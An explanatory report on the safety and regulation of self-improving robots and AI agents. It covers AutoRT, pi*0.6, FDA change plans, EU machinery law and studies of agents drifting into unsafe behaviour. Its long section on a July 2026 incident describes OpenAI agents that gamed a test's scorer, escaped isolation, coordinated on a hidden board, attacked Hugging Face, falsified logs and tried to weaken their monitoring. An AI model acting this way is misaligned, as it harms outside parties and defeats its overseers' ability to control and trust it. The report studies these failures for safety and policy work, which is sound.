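ER 2 does roughly the job of AutoRT's language models, but it receives continuous video, so it can also intervene after a task has begun. In the developer's own tests, reported by Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. It also did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. However, it can still judge only roughly how far a task has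 progressed. When asked which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to, it was right 57.4% of the time.

### Learning from success and failure

AutoRT collected experience without feeding it back into the fleet. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did feed experience back for several tasks, using a VLA named π∗0.6. In their paper of that name, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it practise laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly on real robots. An operator could take over during an attempt to correct a mistake.

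Human raters judged several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined these judgements into a single label, success or failure. The reward followed from that label. Every time step cost one point, and a failed attempt incurred a large penalty at the end. A second model, the value function, learned to predict the total from any moment onwards, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is then

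A = (sum of the rewards over *N* steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts −400 at one moment and −320 fifty steps later. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. The software labels the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action and their labels. When the robot is working, the policy receives the positive label as an input, which steers it towards better actions.

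The software labels every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent and that corrections mainly fix large mistakes. After each round, they started training again from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version. This helped prevent drift, the gradual accumulation of unwanted changes. Drift is also a concern with software agents that modify themselves.

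The practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved failures. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. In a narrower experiment, the researchers targeted one fault, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

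In box assembly, the success rate rose after each of two rounds, but the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and then doubled after the second. A factory that installed every new version automatically would have had slower robots until the second update. The researchers chose which measure to use when judging whether an update was an improvement. The robots supplied much of the experience, but the researchers also chose the tasks, designed the reward, and decided when to retrain and when a new policy was ready.

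The reward does not depend on force or distance from people. In the example above, the advantage is 30 whether the arm passes 30 cm or 3 cm from a bystander's hand. A rater could mark the 3 cm attempt as a failure, but only if they noticed the near miss and considered keeping clear of people part of the task. The researchers evaluated the policies on success rate and completions per hour, neither of which would show that a robot had become rougher.

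*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) already cites a later Physical Intelligence model, π0.7. Other research avoids retraining. *VLRLA* (2026) concerns robots that adapt during deployment through in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model typically adjusts its behaviour in response to recent experience in its input while its parameters stay the same. An approval process triggered only by a new model file would miss such a change.

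### Limits below the language model

A written rule can determine whether a robot tries to pick up a mug beside someone's hand, but it has little influence on how hard the gripper closes or how fast the arm moves, because the language model issues the task and a separate program controls the movement. AutoRT's first rule forbids injuring people, but the check could only apply it to injuries foreseeable from a line of text.

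Ahn and colleagues therefore added conventional safeguards. Each robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and a person could disengage it immediately with a physical button. The robots had to stay within set boundaries. At least one person kept them all in sight unless barriers surrounded the workspace. Staff also removed dangerous objects during normal operation, although the constitution already included an instruction for the language model to avoid them.

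Timing is another reason for a lower layer. *CLIFT* (2026) describes further training an on-device Gemini Robotics model for a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The policy issues 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only after the robot has carried it out. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.4 metres in that time, so a faster layer has to be able to interrupt the movement.

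The humanoid in *CLIFT* does have a faster controller that keeps it balanced and turns the policy's targets into commands for each joint. But that controller was itself trained with machine learning, so it does not guarantee safety just because it runs beneath the policy. A humanoid is also harder to stop safely than AutoRT's wheeled robots, because it may fall on the person who pressed the stop button when its motors lose power, whereas a wheeled base stays upright.

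Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. It also cautions that the models' ability to stop when people enter the work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". That matters because Parada presents stopping for people as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside them. A model that usually stops is a useful extra safeguard, but it should not replace a factory's light barrier or pressure mat.

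International standards already cover much of the physical layer. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1, which addresses the hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which addresses limits on the power and force of robots that share space with people. But a robot can hand a child a cup of scalding coffee without exceeding any limit on force or speed, and preventing that requires a judgement about the task.

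### A new policy under an old filter

Suppose a company keeps AutoRT's constitution and check unchanged but replaces the policy beneath them with a retrained one. Neither AutoRT nor π∗0.6 tests this directly, because AutoRT did not put a retrained policy back under its check, and researchers chose the tasks themselves in π∗0.6. The design of the check still gives a good idea of what would happen.

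AutoRT's ban on certain tasks would still work if its robot policies were retrained, because "Pick up the knife" breaks the same rule whichever policy would carry it out. The matching of tasks to policies is less likely to keep working, because the language model relies on a short written summary of what each policy can do. For RT-2, the summary listed picking, moving, knocking over, placing upright, opening and closing. If retraining adds a skill or damages one, the summary is out of date until somebody rewrites it.

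The check would not detect a change in how the robot carries out a task, because an instruction to make an espresso is the same before and after retraining. If the new policy moves the arm twice as fast, the arm carries four times the kinetic energy into a collision, since kinetic energy is ½*mv*². π∗0.6's gain in output may have come partly from fewer failures, which also raise the number of drinks made per hour. But its reward favours speed, so faster movement is a change to look for.

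A more capable policy also makes the filter's misses more serious. If 20 harmful tasks pass the filter in a year, a policy that completes 4.7% of its tasks, as RT-2 did in AutoRT, would carry out about one of them. A policy with a 90% success rate would carry out 18 with the same filter. Robots can also cause harm by failing at a task, so this comparison does not measure total risk. But an error rate that was accepted for a weak policy needs to be reassessed when the policy improves.

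Monitors that track the policy's internal state could catch some of what a task filter misses. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a monitor called SAFE that predicts imminent failures from a vision-language-action model's internal representations, so that the robot can respond before anything dangerous happens. But retraining can alter those representations, and a monitor calibrated on the old policy may make wrong predictions about the new one, so the monitor needs a new test as well.

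Simulation could speed up testing, since trying every version on real robots is slow. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how policies would behave, including in scenes designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. A company could use such a simulator to screen each retrained policy before release. But generated video contains no force measurements, so tests of contact would still require a physical robot.

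Such tests become more necessary when the layers come from different companies. Hansen and Xu present ER 2's ability to direct any VLA as an advantage, and developers can already use ER 2 through a public interface. Parada reports that the on-device VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Only selected testers have that VLA, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). A developer could therefore combine Google DeepMind's planner with another company's policy on a third company's robot, then retrain the policy without changing the planner. Google DeepMind's safety results for ER 2 would not automatically apply to that combination.

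The terms of use leave much of the responsibility with the developer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, forbids safety-critical uses, including those in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A broad reading could rule out much of what a humanoid might do near people. A developer who goes ahead may break its agreement with Google DeepMind, but someone hurt by the robot never signed that agreement and would still have to find out which of the three companies' products was at fault.

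## Rules for machines that change after approval

A regulator approves a machine based on tests of a particular version. If the maker retrains a robot a month later, or the robot learns something by itself, the approval still stands but the test results describe an earlier version. Requiring a new approval for every change would solve this problem, but it would also delay repairs, and no approval office could keep up with a fleet that learns every day. Regulators use recalls for robotaxis, but a recall comes only after a fault has appeared.

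A regulator can instead approve a list of future changes together with the machine, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. Or it can limit what the machine may do, no matter how the machine changes. The European Union's new machinery law is closer to this second approach.

### Approving the changes along with the device

An American manufacturer normally has to file a new marketing submission each time it wants to modify an authorised medical device significantly, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol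 for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan and authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan may still need one, and the guidance has a flowchart for deciding which ones do, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

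Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. In the first part of its plan, the company describes one kind of change, which is to retrain the model on images from new brands of X-ray machine without changing the software's purpose or the patients it is meant for.

The protocol comes next. The company keeps 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that it never uses for training. Each new version must find enough of them to show that its sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it detects, is very probably at least 90%. If *p* is the share it finds among the *n* = 400 test images, the rule is

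*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≥ 0.90

The left side is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. A version that finds 372 collapsed lungs scores 93%, with a lower end of 90.5%, so it passes. A version that finds 368 scores 92%, but its lower end is 89.3%, so the company is not allowed to release it. A similar rule would cover false alarms.

In the impact assessment, the company considers what could go wrong even if a version passes. Training on new machines could make the software worse on old ones, and an average over all 400 images could hide this. The company might promise to report results for each brand separately and to keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

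The protocol also has to limit the number of attempts. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 4% chance of passing. But if the company tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of 400 images, the chance that at least one passes is slightly more than half. Self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can easily produce that many candidates.

A fixed minimum sensitivity also matters. If the protocol only required each version to be at most one percentage point worse than the last, sensitivity could fall from 93% to 83% over ten updates that all passed.

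### What European law counts as a change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers machines such as industrial robots and cranes. It excludes aircraft and ordinary road vehicles, so drones and robotaxis come under other laws. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to both Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA, *The new European Machinery Regulation*) and the French occupational risk body EUROGIP (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

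The regulation sets special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions by its software, and those data must be kept for a year. For all machines, the regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules if they could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning.

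These are limits on results, and they don't require anyone to list the changes in advance. However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the phrase might cover only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or it might also include the far larger group of models that did all their learning before sale. The difference matters because, according to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product, two of which are self-evolving systems that use machine learning for safety functions. If a saw stops when a camera model detects a hand, and that model never changes after sale, the saw needs an outside assessment on the broad reading but may not on the narrow one.

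The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", and a change qualifies only if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An unplanned software change that makes an arm faster may therefore fall outside the definition if the existing fence is still adequate.

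The definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, but it does not specify how detailed the planning has to be. A manufacturer could write that its robot "will improve its handling through experience" and argue that it foresaw everything the robot later learned. That argument would be weak if someone got hurt, since the ban on hazardous changes would still apply. But the ban only helps if somebody notices the hazard, whereas the FDA reads the list of changes before the device goes on sale.

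The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, is closer to the FDA's approach. Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count if its provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

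### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the two laws

Until this summer, a machine with an AI safety component was due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved machinery to a different annex section of the AI Act, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

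The Omnibus's list of what the Commission must carry over includes the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the article that contains the rule on predetermined changes. The Omnibus left that rule intact for products that remain fully under the AI Act, such as medical devices. Machines will have only the looser test of what the manufacturer "foresaw or planned", unless the Commission adds something stricter. EUROGIP notes that the level of protection for machines in practice will depend on exactly what the Commission's acts contain.

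| | When it applies | Changes that need no new approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Now | Those in the plan the FDA reviewed, if they pass the plan's tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Those the manufacturer foresaw or planned, and unplanned ones that fall short of a "substantial modification" |
| EU AI Act, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 for the high-risk requirements | Those the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment |

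For just over 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the added AI requirements, but its own provisions on self-evolving systems will be in force.

The AI Act's new dates also come with a grace period for older products. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. It is unclear whether something a system learns in use would count as a change to its "design".

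### When an ordinary change makes an agent less safe

A manufacturer can plan a change and still be wrong about its effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied software agents that alter their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to do a task). They found that routine self-improvement often made these agents less safe, with no attacker involved, and called this "misevolution".

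In one of the memory experiments, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and stored the strategies it drew from them. Its model's parameters stayed the same. In a test of harmful programming tasks, the agent refused 99.4% of requests before the repairs and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

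In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a record of earlier jobs and how well they had gone. The models took unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no record. One model told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. But the researchers wrote the records themselves to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how readily models follow a bad lesson and is weak evidence of how often they would learn one.

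A longer simulation showed that an agent can develop unsafe behaviour on its own. The agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe behaviour jumped. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers.

Retraining the model reduced safety more slowly. Absolute-Zero, in which one model sets itself programming problems and solves them, became less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on its own failures, avoided phishing websites before training but clicked on them afterwards.

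The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered programming questions in one step. An optimiser searched for a better procedure over 20 rounds and settled on one that generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the change looks harmless and many engineers would approve it. This happened partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most dangerous.

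To test how safely agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time.

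Simple remedies helped to varying degrees. When the researchers told that model to check whether a project was safe, it refused 69% of the time. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Safety training after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%.

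These agents wrote code and answered customers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about a robot arm in 2027. The experiments are more useful as a warning about how to write a change plan. A plan that permits an agent to "store summaries of completed jobs" accurately describes the change to the coding agent, but a reader could not predict the effect from it. Also requiring the agent to refuse, say, 95% of harmful requests would have exposed the problem at once. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against using lists of permitted changes alone, and against tests that measure only job performance, than against the FDA's combination of a list and a test.

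An agent's memory is harder to fit into such a plan, because the agent can store a new lesson after every job. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration, but inspectors would have to decide whether a stored lesson such as "refunds please customers" counts as configuration.

### Two approved machines that adapt to each other

All of these tests concern one system at a time. In a warehouse, a robot arm from one company might lower crates onto a self-driving cart from another. Suppose that when both are new, the cart comes to a stop 0.8 seconds before the crate reaches it. The arm's plan allows it to learn to lower crates up to 0.5 seconds earlier. The cart's plan allows it to learn to arrive up to 0.5 seconds later, so that it wastes less time waiting. If the arm lowers *a* seconds earlier and the cart arrives *c* seconds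 later, the remaining margin is

*m* = 0.8 − *a* − *c*

Each company tests its own machine at the limit of its plan, with the other machine unchanged, and finds a margin of 0.3 seconds. If both machines reach their limits, each is still within its approved changes, but the margin is −0.2 seconds and the crate comes down while the cart is still moving.

The companies could prevent this by dividing the margin between them, if they knew about each other's plans. Machines that respond to each other are harder to plan for. Suppose two arms pass parts back and forth, and each learns to speed up by 1.1% for every 1% that the other does. If the first arm becomes 1% faster, the second becomes 1.1% faster, and the first then becomes 1.21% faster. After 20 such exchanges, the first arm is about 45% faster than when it was approved, and its movements carry roughly twice the energy. If each arm responded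 by 0.9% instead of 1.1%, the increase would die away. The increase grows when the two responses multiplied together exceed 1, but a company that tests its arm beside a partner with a fixed speed learns only its own arm's response.

The FDA reviews each plan with the submission for a particular device. An insulin pump and a glucose sensor from different manufacturers could each have a plan. The pump's manufacturer can test each new version of the pump, but only with the sensor's current version.

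The Machinery Regulation goes further by counting several machines as one if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". Their safety controls must then work coherently across all of them. The stop controls of machines designed to work together must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A company that installs the arm and the cart as a single production line therefore has to consider them together. The rules fit less well when machines only share a floor or have different owners. Even the limit on self-evolving systems might not help with the two arms, because an arm that moves faster can still be doing its defined task within its defined space.

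A good reply to this is that nobody needs to predict how two machines will adapt if firm limits hold and somebody monitors the results. A maximum speed would stop the two arms from speeding each other up indefinitely. A sensor that blocks the arm until the cart is stationary would make the lost margin harmless, whatever either machine had learned. Engineers already know how to build such limits. The AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The Commission must carry this duty over to machinery by August 2028.

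Limits of this kind are the best available protection against dangers that someone can name and measure, such as speed, force and distance. They protect less against an agent that has learned a bad lesson about refunds, or a scheduler that gradually sends more carts through the aisle where people walk. Monitoring could detect such problems, depending on how fast they develop. Checks every ten rounds would have shown Absolute-Zero's slow decline in time, but the customer-service agent could have gone several rounds with its new habit before the next check.

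Monitoring also requires someone who can see both machines. The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions to be kept for a year, solely to demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request. That provision gives the arm's manufacturer no right to see the cart's records, and the authority needs a reason to ask for either machine's. The warehouse operator is better placed because it can watch both machines every day and make access to their records a condition of purchase. When two delivery robots with different owners meet on a pavement, there may be no one who can monitor both.

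## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 software agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the agents, started them and given them their tasks. A company that owns every member of a network can in principle watch them all, but OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. No robots took part, and the harm was to computer systems and private data.

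### A test that the agents tried to cheat

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

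The isolation failed in both respects. OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, on a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

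Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into its target. But they had also read the research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have had full marks almost immediately.

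On 11 July, one agent got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. They ran commands on dozens of servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and less to steal answers. They used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The motive matters for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet would not deter an agent that wants to know how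 it will be scored.

The evidence for either reading is fairly weak. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and the researchers did not have time to inspect its classifications in detail. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model.

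The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's planned remedies. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader called for investigators with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the agency that investigated Waymo's school-bus incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and says this could take weeks or months.

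A later analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors points to the scoring. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports their finding that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns one point, goes unnoticed with probability *q*, and costs *c* points if someone notices. The expected gain from cheating is

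*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*

and admitting defeat earns zero. If *c* = 0, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. If *c* = 1, cheating pays only when it goes unnoticed more than half the time. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. A penalty in the test would only have helped, though, if training had already taught the model to avoid such penalties.

### A habit learned in training

The agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original and copied it. The program rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings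 for unintended tools. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common.

This makes the research model a self-improving system that changed in a direction nobody had approved. OpenAI's engineers had approved the training, but the individual changes only had to pass automated checks, which mostly tested results rather than methods.

The same history helps explain why the first repair failed. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that hosted the board, which erased all the messages. Within two days, the research model's agents had set up another board. Deleting the messages removed the agents' shared memory but did not change the parameters of the model, which had been in training while the earlier board existed. Zhou and colleagues' ordering of changes by depth predicts this difficulty.

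### Authority, visibility and the power to stop

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message asking others for a file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
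| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
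| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |

In theory, this was a centralised regime. OpenAI admitted every agent by starting it, authorised its actions through the task instructions, decided how to train the model, and could end any run.

The message board worked more like a distributed regime. Any agent that found it could join. Agents gave each other jobs, and one sent out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. They developed rules for shared equipment, including "HOLD" and "VETO" messages, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nobody had planned this kind of coordination, which laboratory studies of agent groups examine under controlled conditions.

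The agents still had their instructions from OpenAI, and they often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. Another paused because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but a third then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents in this situation were still receiving instructions from other agents, but no new ones from OpenAI.

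An OpenAI team had seen activity on the board in late May, and responders traced an alert to it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the board or how significant the agents' contact was. They treated the problem as a compromised service, fixed the flaw they knew about and let testing resume. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Better sensors would not have been enough, because the people with the most authority to respond lacked information their colleagues already had.

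OpenAI's ability to stop the agents also had gaps. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the test until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents inside OpenAI's own network read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. OpenAI appears to have lacked the complete list of versions that a reliable shutdown requires.

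Hugging Face had no authority over the agents, but it could lock them out of its own systems, and did so on 13 July. The attack had weakened by then, because a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but don't know which one. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had decided to stop the attack at that point.

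Responsibility for the harm was simpler to assign than if the agents had had several owners, since one company owned them all. But Hugging Face first had to learn which company that was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered its own role.

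### The pause and the new monitoring

OpenAI locked away the research model. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. A pause stops new habits from forming and gives engineers time for repairs, but it does not correct habits a model already has. By mid-October, Financiarul reported that OpenAI had also decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and had again suspended training of its most advanced systems.

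OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Other AI models check this text and the agents' actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

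The rule about pausing may be more useful than the monitors. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, they would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. These comparisons assume that staff follow the rule even when a pause delays important work.

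OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own judgement about a past event. OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. A stronger test would use kinds of misconduct that the monitors' developers had not seen, and would also count false alarms.

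It is also unclear how reliable the monitors' logs are. OpenAI says that none of the attempts to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its monitors read. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, though most were small, obvious experiments. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate record, or if OpenAI overlooked those cases.

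In October, t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) reported two further incidents in which OpenAI's agents had tried to weaken their own monitoring. OpenAI evidently noticed them, which is somewhat encouraging. But detected incidents don't show how many the monitors miss, and there is still no independent evidence that the new system works.

### From software agents to robots

Any lesson for robots has to rest on argument. The organisational failure applies most directly, because one department can fail to pass a warning to another whether it concerns software or a robot. Robot fleets also share servers for maps, updates and recordings, so robots that passed their tests separately could still influence each other through those servers.

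The likelihood of an attack in this case cannot be assumed for other systems. OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent, reduced its safeguards and given it a hacking task. It also ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days. A warehouse robot with a fixed set of movements and no general-purpose access to a computer has far fewer ways to depart from its task.

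Robots differ most from software agents in how they can be stopped. OpenAI could end a test without physically endangering anyone, so half an hour to examine an alert was reasonable. A driverless truck at 50 km/h covers 25 km in that time. Its operator also can't simply cut the power, as the cars that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads showed. Before an alert comes, someone has to work out where and how the robot can stop safely.

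## Household robots and online agents that depend on one server

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face. Robot vacuum cleaners, by contrast, belong to the households that buy them, and the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belong to thousands of different people. A network with dispersed ownership, where the members have many owners, can still lack distributed control, where members decide what to do by themselves or with their neighbours. A quick test for central control is whether anyone could reach every member at short notice without asking any of the owners.

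### The DJI Romo

The Romo is a robot vacuum cleaner from the Chinese drone maker DJI. It costs around $2,000, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, and has a camera and a microphone. It finds its own way around the furniture, so control over its movements is mostly local. The owner schedules it through a phone app, which communicates with the robot through DJI's servers.

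Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the messages go to a central server called a broker, which sorts them into channels. An owner should be able to open only the channels of their own robot. DJI's broker checked that a user had a valid token, a digital key that proves who someone is, but did not properly check which robots belonged to that user. One valid token therefore opened the channels of thousands of robots.

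Sammy Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona, was trying to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with his own robot's token. About 7,000 robots responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. During a demonstration for the reporter, his laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was more than 10,000.

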